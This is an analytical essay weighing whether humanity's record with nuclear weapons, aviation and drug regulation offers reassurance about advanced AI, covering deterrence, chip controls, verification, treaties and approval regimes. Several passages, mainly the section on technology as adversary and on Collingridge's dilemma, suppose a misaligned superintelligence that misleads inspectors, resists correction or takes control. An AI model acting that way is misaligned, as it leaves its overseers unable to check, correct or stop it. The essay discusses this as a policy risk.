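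Rendall thinks skill and luck both helped the world avoid nuclear war, and compares deterrence to flying. Passengers who land safely credit the pilot and the aircraft's design, usually rightly, but aircraft occasionally crash, so a safe landing is also partly luck. He puts the yearly risk of nuclear war closer to one in a hundred than one in a million, and concludes that without major change a war is bound to come eventually. That conclusion fails if the risk keeps shrinking fast enough, just as people could survive an endless series of AI systems if each were sufficiently safer than the last. Rendall also warns that a long run without disaster can make people careless. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, NASA officials grew more relaxed about small flaws as flights kept returning safely.

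### Would anyone be here to notice?

A more radical reason to distrust the record is that survivors will always find a past without a catastrophe that killed everyone, however dangerous that past was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) developed this idea in *Anthropic Shadow*, mainly for natural disasters. Baum and colleagues apply it to nuclear war.

Ćirković and colleagues imagine a volcanic eruption with a 50% chance of happening in a given period, which humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving. There is then a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive and a 45% chance of one that kills everyone. Only people in the first two cases can look back, and one in eleven of them (5 in 55) will find an eruption. The true chance, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. That ratio grows without limit as the eruption becomes deadlier, so Ćirković and colleagues say people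 should have "no confidence" in history as a guide to events that would certainly kill everyone.

Ćirković and colleagues also use this argument to claim that a precedent from physics should reassure nobody. Physicists have taken the Earth's survival as evidence that particle colliders are safe, because cosmic rays have struck it for some 4.5 billion years with more energy than any collider can produce.

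Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the anthropic shadow does not exist. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet, the absence of fatal heart attacks among them is almost no evidence about the diet, because they were chosen for having survived. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence that the diet is healthy. The shadow argument treats humanity like the centenarians, but Thomas thinks humanity's long survival is informative.

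Thomas's main example is Jack, who belongs to a late generation on a planet where eruptions can be fatal and wants to estimate how often they happen. Thomas compares him with Jacob, who flips a coin many times to find out how biased it is. Jacob's dog sometimes barks at heads, but this time it stays silent, which is evidence that there were few heads. Once Jacob has counted the heads, though, the silence gives him no further evidence about the bias, because the dog reacts to heads and not to the bias. Likewise, once Jack has counted the eruptions, the fact that none of them was fatal gives him no further evidence about how often they happen.

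Unlike a bark, which doesn't kill Jacob, a fatal eruption would have prevented Jack from existing. Thomas therefore adds Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's volcanoes from a safe distance. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth was dead, so the anthropic shadow doesn't affect her evidence, and she should expect the true rate to be close to the observed one. Jack knows everything relevant that Jill knows, so he should agree with her.

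This also explains where the factor of 5.5 misleads. Suppose Jack finds one eruption in eleven periods. That is typical of survivors if the true chance per period is 50%, but at that chance only about one world in 700 would survive so long. Once survival is counted too, his whole record is about 72 times as likely if the true chance is one in eleven as if it is 50%. Ćirković and colleagues consider what survivors would see but neglect how rare survivors would be, a mistake that Thomas calls base-rate neglect. His reply depends, as he acknowledges, on a contested view of when people should match their beliefs to known chances, but it seems right. On his reasoning, the planet's survival is evidence about colliders.

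Even if Thomas were wrong, the shadow would be small for nuclear weapons, because most nuclear wars would leave many people alive to remember them. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, argues that the size of the distortion depends on the ratio between today's population and the population after a war. One way to estimate the effect is to pick a person at random from everyone alive today across many possible histories since 1949. If a war would have halved the population, that person would be about 17 times as likely to find no war in their past at a yearly risk of 1% as at 5%, compared with 24 times in the simple calculation. If a war would have killed nine people in ten, the ratio would still be about 5. Only histories in which a war killed everyone would be left out entirely, since they would have nobody to pick.

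### How much comfort is left

If AI is like the bomb in every way that matters, and people manage it equally well, then eighty years without nuclear war make a yearly risk of catastrophe of 5% very unlikely. But the record is consistent with a yearly risk of 0.1%, which means about a 5% chance of catastrophe over fifty years, and with a yearly risk of 1%, which means about a 39% chance. This offers some reassurance to anyone who thought that rivals with such a weapon were bound to use it within a generation, but much less than people usually want when they say that humanity has handled this sort of thing before. An AI catastrophe might also be one that nobody survived.

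A pessimist can make this case without claiming that AI is new, and it would count just as much against relying on nuclear deterrence for another eighty years. To draw more reassurance from the precedent, an optimist has to explain why nobody used the bomb again, not just count the years, and show that the same reasons would restrain AI.

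## Whether the causes of nuclear restraint exist for AI

People who say that the world has handled the bomb may mean that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, or that only a few states have built one. The lack of use is usually attributed to fear of retaliation and a taboo, and the limited spread to the scarcity of bomb material, the difficulty of hiding tests and factories, and treaties that let inspectors in. Another cause is that a bomb has no aims of its own, so it was enough to restrain its owners. People seldom list this cause because it is so obvious.

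| Cause of restraint | How it works | Does it carry over to advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence between a few identifiable states | Anyone who attacks expects ruin in return | Partly. It should still discourage nuclear war, but it does little to stop anyone building AI |
| Scarce fissile material | Nobody can make a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium | Partly. The best chips are scarce for now, but people can copy a finished model |
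| Detectable tests and facilities | Rivals notice a weapons programme in time to react | Partly. Large data centres are visible, but what runs inside them is not |
| Inspections and treaties | States can check that others keep their promises | Partly, and with more difficulty |
| Taboo on use | Leaders fear disgrace if they use the weapon | Hardly at all for AI in general, perhaps for particular uses |
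| A weapon with no aims | Restraining people is enough | Yes for AI that remains a tool, no for a misaligned superintelligence |

### Deterrence between states

During the Cold War, each superpower could have destroyed the other even after a surprise attack, because it kept many weapons out of reach, for example on submarines. Strategists call this ability a *secure second strike* and the resulting stalemate *mutual assured destruction* (MAD). MAD worked best when there were few nuclear states, everyone could identify an attacker, and leaders wanted their countries to survive.

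The political scientist James Fearon thinks AGI will leave this stalemate in place. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a state hoping to disarm a nuclear rival in one blow would have to carry out a very complex plan that it could never test. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from computer networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. This resembles Yudkowsky's argument about having only one try, except that here it is the attacker who has only one.

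Fearon worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Such people are hard to identify and may not care about retaliation, so deterrence is a poor defence against them. Deterrence also does nothing to stop a company or government from building a dangerous AI system in peacetime unless rivals threaten the builders.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

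In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed such a threat, called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly and, if necessary, by striking data centres. The main trigger would be a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without people. The three think states will be tempted to behave this way whatever anyone recommends, and they want to make the behaviour predictable, with agreed warnings, inspections and data centres far from cities.

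MAIM's name recalls MAD, but MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of attacking first. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that the two arrangements differ. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and say the case for it depends on AI's own features. This defence is reasonable, but it means the long peace under MAD is hardly evidence that MAIM would work.

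Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having rivals destroy it, so it might as well try. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that sabotage would probably only cause delay, because developers can return to an earlier saved copy of their model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a state expecting sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. They also think AI projects are currently easy to disrupt, because data centres are too big and hot to bury easily and the chip supply chain is fragile.

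Rivals would also have to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that it had trained cheaply. Counting chips and data centres would not have revealed the improved algorithms behind it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival has a 2% chance each year of being close to superintelligence, and that spies would notice 90% of real cases but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Only about 16% of alarms would then be correct, and most attacks would hit ordinary projects. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the dangerous stage to last months or years, which would leave time to check. They add that deterrence can work without exact limits, since American generals have said they might answer a destructive cyberattack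 with nuclear weapons but have never said how destructive it would have to be.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any state could get far enough ahead to make sabotage necessary, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that leaders would believe the threat, because everyone would have to be confident that rivals took superintelligence seriously enough to risk a war over it. North Korea bet, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting the bomb. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point and adds that better hardware and algorithms would probably make any such arrangement temporary.

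Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that many of these objections apply to any race for superintelligence. If states will be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, some rules may be better than none. But even if they are right, they have shown only that MAIM is safer than a race without rules, and people who cite the nuclear peace usually hope for more than that.

### Uranium, chips and copies

A state that wants a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are rare and hard to make. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares enriching uranium with training an AI model, because both depend on an input that few can produce, which for AI is advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips and nuclear material are also both expensive and countable, have peaceful and military uses, and come from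 a handful of suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The United States began restricting exports of the best chips in October 2022. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would deny the best chips to countries that refused to join.

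Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), for three reasons. AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium. A better AI system is worth somewhat more than a worse one, whereas even one old-fashioned bomb transforms a state's position. They accept that chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but point to reports of large-scale smuggling into China, the chance that Chinese firms will learn to make equally good chips, and algorithms that need fewer chips for the same result.

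Their objection about withholding an input is the most damaging to a chip treaty. Their objection about value is weaker, because they allow that superintelligence, the case pessimists care about, might give its first owner a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

AI's commercial value also makes it harder to control. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The United States can therefore offer nearly 50 countries help with peaceful nuclear energy and ask them to give up those steps. There is no similar bargain for AI, because the ability to find and repair faults in a customer's software can also be used to find faults to attack.

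The computing needed to train a model of a given ability shrinks from year to year, while the amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb is fixed by physics. If the computing needed halved every year, a treaty that banned training on more than 100,000 chips would have to lower its limit to about 3,000 after five years to keep out the same models. A trained model also costs almost nothing to copy. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to a company publishing its model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with moderate skill can then use the model without paying for the training.

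In an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's risks are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government controls. They say that enforcing nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military force, and was possible only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. AI has no equivalent, they argue, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open models, license new releases and perhaps control what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation *brittle* because it relies on a single chokepoint, so one discovery that made training cheap could defeat it and leave society with no other protection. They would rather spend the effort on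 resilience, such as repairing the software of hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

This argument is persuasive about misuse. If criminals will have an ability within months anyway, delaying them helps only if people use the time to prepare. The argument is much less persuasive about a misaligned superintelligence. Open models are a few months behind the best ones partly because there are better ones to follow, so a limit on everyone, including the leaders, could slow both. Resilience would also help little if the first system to escape control could defeat every defence. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect such a system, so they can reasonably leave the case out, but their argument doesn't address the concerns of people who do.

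### What outsiders can see and check

The superpowers could monitor much of each other's arsenal from a distance because satellites could photograph missile silos, which stay in one place. Underground tests were harder to monitor because seismographs could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the two sides discussing inspections for this reason in early 1963, during talks on a complete test ban. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. According to Daley, each government based its number on how much doubt it could tolerate and the risk that inspectors might be spies, not on a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

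A big AI training run is easy to notice in some ways, because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power and cooling. These signs appear before the model is finished, so rivals might have time to object. But the same data centre can train a forbidden model one month and serve ordinary customers the next. To tell which it is doing, inspectors would need records that could reveal how a company builds its best products or how quickly a state could mobilise its computers for war.

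Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because an inspector at a power station learned little about the country's other military forces, whereas an inspector who examined an advanced AI model could learn a lot. They therefore recommend that, instead of trying to control AI itself, leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring it to use distinct hardware.

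Inspectors would also have to know what to measure. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes, experts can check nuclear measurements against objective standards. No equivalent test shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Attempts to understand the inner workings of models have not yet produced results that all experts would accept.

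The case for optimism relies on hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a 2023 study of arms control by Baker, who thinks that with enough preparation the difficulties could be "reduced to levels that were successfully managed in nuclear arms control". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes some of that preparation, including inspecting chip factories and documenting every chip transfer. Such routine work has a nuclear precedent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that more than 23,000 seals guard material and equipment at nuclear facilities against tampering.

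Daley is more cautious because he thinks improving one part of verification can make another part worse. Fear of spying leads a state to share less. The remaining doubt gives opponents at home and abroad a reason to demand more access, which increases the state's fear of spying. Better AI tools would help inspectors spot cheating but would also help them infer secrets from harmless-looking records. He still thinks large training runs are worth monitoring for now, mainly to give each side warning of what the other is doing. But a state that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to agree even to this monitoring.

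### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first serious attempt to control the bomb failed. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Nations would have surrendered nuclear technology to an international body, which would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity. Support faded because of growing hostility between the superpowers, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. According to a historical study reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to make American dominance permanent. By 1949 the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

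A less ambitious agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, did better. Under it, states without the bomb promised not to acquire it. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, forecast that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Four of them, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, never built any. The superpowers expected more states to seek the bomb and quietly worked together on the treaty. The same study argues that this cooperation became possible only when the superpowers were equally vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small. According to a column that ArcaMax syndicated, 13 nations had, sought or were considering nuclear weapons around 1960. Nine have them today, and two others are considering or pursuing them.

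The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves only part of the credit for nuclear restraint, since some countries gave up the idea of building a bomb for other reasons, such as American protection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left and built a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe think that inspections made it much harder for Iran to hide its programme, but Israel and the United States still bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Other arms control agreements have not lasted. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the United States left a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, and that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the last major treaty limiting long-range weapons.

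This history is only partly reassuring about superintelligence, for two reasons. First, the NPT came 23 years after Hiroshima, when both superpowers had long experience of living with the bomb. If a failed first attempt at superintelligence would be irrecoverable, states will have to agree before they have any such experience, as they failed to do with the Baruch Plan. Second, the standard of success would be higher. Limiting nuclear weapons to nine states was a considerable achievement because ownership alone does not kill anyone. But if a misaligned superintelligence would be fatal wherever it appeared, a treaty as effective as the NPT could still leave nine states each able to cause a catastrophe.

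Optimists can answer that an AI treaty would have to achieve far less if AI's risks are closer to those of ordinary weapons. Partial success would then be very valuable, as it was with nuclear weapons.

### The taboo on use

No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, even against countries that could not retaliate. Many scholars think deterrence alone cannot explain this, and that leaders came to see nuclear weapons as shameful in a way that other powerful weapons were not. Eoin McNamara credits the NPT with helping turn this feeling into an international norm. He hopes similar norms will discourage dangerous AI practices.

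A taboo needs a clear line between using something and not using it, and AI has no such line. Companies and governments use it every day and profit from it. Hiroshima and Nagasaki also showed everyone what nuclear weapons do, while several studies in Hatz's review note that there is no comparable agreement about the risks of AI. If the first unmistakable demonstration of AI's dangers were a system permanently taking control, it would come too late for a taboo to form.

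Taboos could still form around narrower practices. Governments might treat letting an AI decide on a nuclear launch as unthinkable, since that decision is rare, easy to describe and obviously terrible to get wrong. A taboo on training systems above some level of ability would be harder to sustain, because researchers disagree about the danger and the first country to break it might expect a large reward. Scientists helped establish the nuclear norms by warning about the danger. McNamara points out that AI experts have also warned the public, but that their field has closer ties to commercial interests than the government nuclear programmes had.

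### When the technology itself may be the adversary

Nuclear weapons do not act on their own. This helped in every near miss of the Cold War, because the weapons stayed idle while people worked out whether an alarm was real. Hendrycks and Khoja say that superintelligence "would not be a mere tool", and quote the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's remark that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

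If that is right, several other causes of restraint weaken as well. Nobody can deter a misaligned system by threatening the country that built it, unless the system cares about that country. Inspectors would have to examine something that might mislead them. And because the system might act on its own, restraint would have to begin before anyone built it, whereas deterrence and the nuclear taboo have restrained people who already had the bomb. The system's potential to act on its own is the most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons, and it is relevant because it removes a condition that the other causes depended on.

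Horowitz and Kahn say AI is a general-purpose technology and "not a weapon at all", and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of it as a tool. If either view is right, restraining people would be enough, as it was with nuclear weapons.

The possibility of an uncontrollable system could even help states cooperate. A country that won a nuclear arms race might have hoped to dominate its rivals, but a country that built a superintelligence it could not control would be among the victims. This gives the leading country a selfish reason to stop, but only if its government thinks the danger outweighs the potential gains. A government that expects to stay in control will still want to win the race.

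### What the comparison is good for

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, asked what scholars actually do with the nuclear comparison. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that draws on nuclear history or strategy to give advice about AI, followed up the references, and ended up with 43 studies. They deal with four problems:

- how people first tried to govern a transformative technology, as with the Baruch Plan
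- strategy and security between rival states, including arms races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs nuclear inspections
- safety regulation within one country, with lessons from nuclear power

She finds that the comparison can be useful even when the two technologies are not closely similar. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help analysts describe where AI differs. Analysts can also use it to identify mistakes to avoid. For example, one study found that Soviet spies had undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb, and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time later. The comparison also makes bold ideas respectable, because statesmen once seriously discussed handing the bomb to an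 international body.

Her selection probably makes the comparison look somewhat more useful than it is. She left out work that makes no recommendations for AI and work that doesn't examine a nuclear case closely, so scholars who decided the comparison was useless and moved on are unlikely to appear. Her main point is still sound, but it doesn't help the optimists much, because none of the three uses gives a reason to expect that AI will turn out as well as nuclear weapons have. The scrapie comparison was useful in the same limited way.

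### The same difference and opposite policies

Many people who insist that AI is unlike nuclear weapons oppose strict controls. Horowitz and Kahn want governments to work through existing bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, and think that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" would take time from more practical work. Kapoor and Narayanan want to strengthen society's defences without restricting AI companies. They think that because AI has no equivalent of uranium, tight control would have serious drawbacks and would probably fail.

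MIRI starts from much the same difference and reaches the opposite conclusion. *Refining MAIM* says that AI abilities advance broadly and unpredictably, and that foreign governments cannot easily monitor them. It concludes that a red line close to superintelligence would be useless, and that the line should come much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

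Both sides could be right that AI is harder to control than uranium, but what to do about it depends on how bad failure would be. If the worst likely outcome is a wave of cyberattacks, an intrusive system of control with many gaps may do more harm than good. If the worst outcome is extinction and it is reasonably likely, the same gaps are a reason to control more things and start sooner. Pessimists who favour a treaty generally reason the second way. The draft *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require owners to switch off AI hardware when inspectors can't be sure it is staying within the rules, and inspectors to keep checking that it stays off.

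## Whether regulatory learning from aviation and drugs transfers to AI

Horowitz and Kahn prefer existing regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to nuclear-style treaties. Their preference draws on a reassuring precedent, since medicines and aeroplanes were far more dangerous a century ago and regulation did much to make them safer. Pessimists usually reply that regulators are too slow for AI.

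### Slow rules and late knowledge

The complaint that law and regulation change more slowly than the technology they govern is older than modern AI. This tendency is called the *pacing problem*, a term the American law professor Gary Marchant did much to popularise. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), by Marchant and Allenby, collected possible remedies. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Marchant adds that regulators traditionally asked whether a product was safe and whether it worked, while new technologies also raise questions about privacy and autonomy. For AI, his *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* favours *soft law*, meaning codes, standards and guidelines that nobody can enforce in court. He concedes that it may be "the worst form of governance, except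 for all the others". Organisations can write soft law quickly, but companies can ignore it.

Regulators were slow with aviation and drugs too, so slow regulation of AI does not by itself make those precedents inapplicable. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the United States had no federal law on aircraft safety until 1926. After ChatGPT's release, it took less than four years for the European Commission to gain the power to fine the makers of such models. But early aeroplanes were too small for the delay in regulating them to do much damage.

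The British scholar David Collingridge described a deeper difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people have to know about them while they can still change the technology. Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time people know enough, change has become slow and expensive. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this is usually because the people who profit from the technology have become numerous enough to obstruct control. Leaded petrol is a good example of this.

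Technology Liberation Front says the dilemma is, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. That seems wrong to me, because even a very fast regulator would face the dilemma if it did not yet know what to prohibit.

Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and preferring technologies that stay *corrigible*, meaning easy to correct once a mistake is found. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* connects his work with more recent thinking about responsible innovation. The pessimists' fear fits his account closely, but the obstacle to late correction would be new. Companies and motorists resisted giving up leaded petrol, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might itself resist correction.

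Aviation and drug regulation each address half of the dilemma. Aviation regulators have found ways to keep changing aircraft long after people come to depend on them. Drug regulators hold a product back until its maker knows more about it.

### How flying became safe

Before an airline can use a new model of aircraft, a regulator must approve the design, a step called *type certification*. The manufacturer and the regulator agree on which rules apply, and the manufacturer then shows by calculation and testing that the design meets them. A wing, for instance, must withstand one and a half times the greatest load engineers expect in service. Once the design is approved, inspectors need only check that each aircraft matches it.

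When an aircraft crashes, investigators look for the cause. Under international rules that date from 1951, they do this only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States the investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has been independent of the transport department since 1975. Independence matters because the regulator may be partly at fault. The NTSB can only make recommendations, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can turn them into binding orders that forbid airlines to fly a type of aircraft until they have repaired it.

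Regulators also learn from near misses. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to go. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That crew reported it, but United warned only its own pilots. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry, so that pilots could admit mistakes to an agency with no power to punish them.

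Fixes can take a long time even when the system works. On 17 July 1996, a TWA Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Divers and salvage crews recovered most of the wreckage from the seabed, and investigators reassembled a large part of the fuselage.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 1996 | The aircraft explodes |
| December 1996 | The NTSB recommends making the vapour in fuel tanks less explosive |
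| August 2000 | The NTSB concludes that vapour in the centre tank exploded, probably because of a short circuit |
| 2001 | The FAA orders manufacturers to look for anything that could cause a spark in a tank |
| November 2005 | The FAA proposes a rule on the vapour itself |
| July 2008 | The FAA adopts the rule and gives airlines about nine years to refit older aircraft |

The rule came twelve years after the explosion. In the meantime airlines kept flying aircraft with the same weakness, and in 2001 a fuel tank blew up on the ground in Bangkok and killed a flight attendant. People could tolerate the delay because such explosions were extremely rare and each one destroyed a single aircraft.

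The long-run results are excellent. According to the insurer Allianz, American airlines had about 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, fewer than two ten years later, and around 0.1 by the early 2010s. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has calculated the worldwide risk of death each time a passenger boards:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
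| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk of flying fell by a factor of about 39 in half a century. Regulation was only part of the reason. Engines, radar and flight simulators also improved, though many of these improvements began with something investigators learned from a crash.

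The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the system can fail. Boeing had added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high, and the software relied on one sensor at a time. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and did not fully grasp how powerful the software had become. On 29 October 2018 a bad sensor reading led to the crash of a Lion Air flight, which killed 189 people. The FAA ordered a change to pilots' instructions nine days later. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let the aircraft fly while Boeing revised the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed and killed another 157. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days.

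Type certification failed to stop a dangerous aircraft design, largely because the regulator relied on the manufacturer's account of it, and the problem was corrected only after two crashes. Certifying AI models based on their developers' tests would likely have the same weakness.

### Proof before release

Drug regulation also began with disasters. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing its safety, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law then required makers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

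Under the modern procedure, a company first tests a drug on cells and animals, then asks the FDA for permission to try it on people.

- In phase 1, between about 20 and 100 volunteers take it, mainly so that researchers can find a safe dose.
- In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works.
- In phase 3, usually between 300 and 3,000 patients take part, and researchers assign them at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment.

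The FDA then reviews the evidence. If it approves the drug, doctors and the company continue to report side effects after it goes on sale, because trials can miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, the chance that a trial of 3,000 patients will include no cases is about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If it strikes one in 10,000, the chance is about 74%. Such a side effect eventually shows up as more patients take the drug. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 20 million Americans had taken it by then.

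The key feature of drug regulation is that the company bears the burden of proving its drug safe. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, want to apply this principle to the riskiest AI systems. Each company would have to give a regulator a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that its system does not pose unacceptable risks.

If companies need approval before they can sell a product, a slow regulator delays the product rather than leaving the public exposed to it. The pacing problem is therefore more an argument against letting companies sell until somebody stops them than against requiring approval first. Delay also harms people, since some patients die waiting for a good drug. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that a tightening of the American rules in 1962 had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half.

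### What Frances Kelsey knew about thalidomide

The tightening in 1962 was a response to thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957 and that some doctors gave to pregnant women for nausea. The American firm Richardson-Merrell applied for FDA approval in September 1960, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency the month before. Under the 1938 law, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey replied that the evidence was incomplete, and she did so again each time the company sent more, which restarted the 60 days.

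Early in 1961 Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing thalidomide for the US Food and Drug Administration, read a letter in a British medical journal from a doctor whose patients had suffered nerve damage after taking the drug for a long time. She asked Richardson-Merrell, the company applying to sell it in the United States, about the nerve damage, and then asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked the drug to severe malformations in babies, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. Worldwide, thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies.

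Kelsey held thalidomide back because the company had not shown it to be safe. She did not foresee the malformations, at least until late in the review. Her decision is the best evidence that an approval system can deal with the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, since a regulator can refuse a product without knowing what is wrong with it.

The case is less comforting for AI because the evidence that ended the application came from people harmed in other countries. The tests of the day were unlikely to reveal the danger, so if no country had sold the drug, Richardson-Merrell might in time have produced enough paperwork to satisfy the FDA. A regulator facing a global catastrophe would have no other country to learn from.

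Thalidomide also harmed some children in the United States. The company had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for trials, which the rules hardly restricted, and about 20,000 patients took them. The FDA counted 17 American children with malformations, including some whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad. Congress responded in October 1962 with a law that ended automatic approval, required proof that drugs work, and put trials on people under FDA control.

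### Four conditions

Both systems depend on conditions that AI meets only in part.

| Condition | Aviation | Drugs | AI in 2026 | A misaligned AI able to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many separate failures that society survives | A crash destroys one aircraft | Early trials expose few people | Yes, so far | No |
| A stable product | A design flies for decades | The molecule never changes | Barely | No, if it can modify itself |
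| A harm that people can measure | Crashes and near misses | Illness and death, against a comparison group | For errors and break-ins, but hardly for aims | Only if it cannot hide the harm |
| Time between versions | Years | Often a decade or more | Months | Possibly much less |

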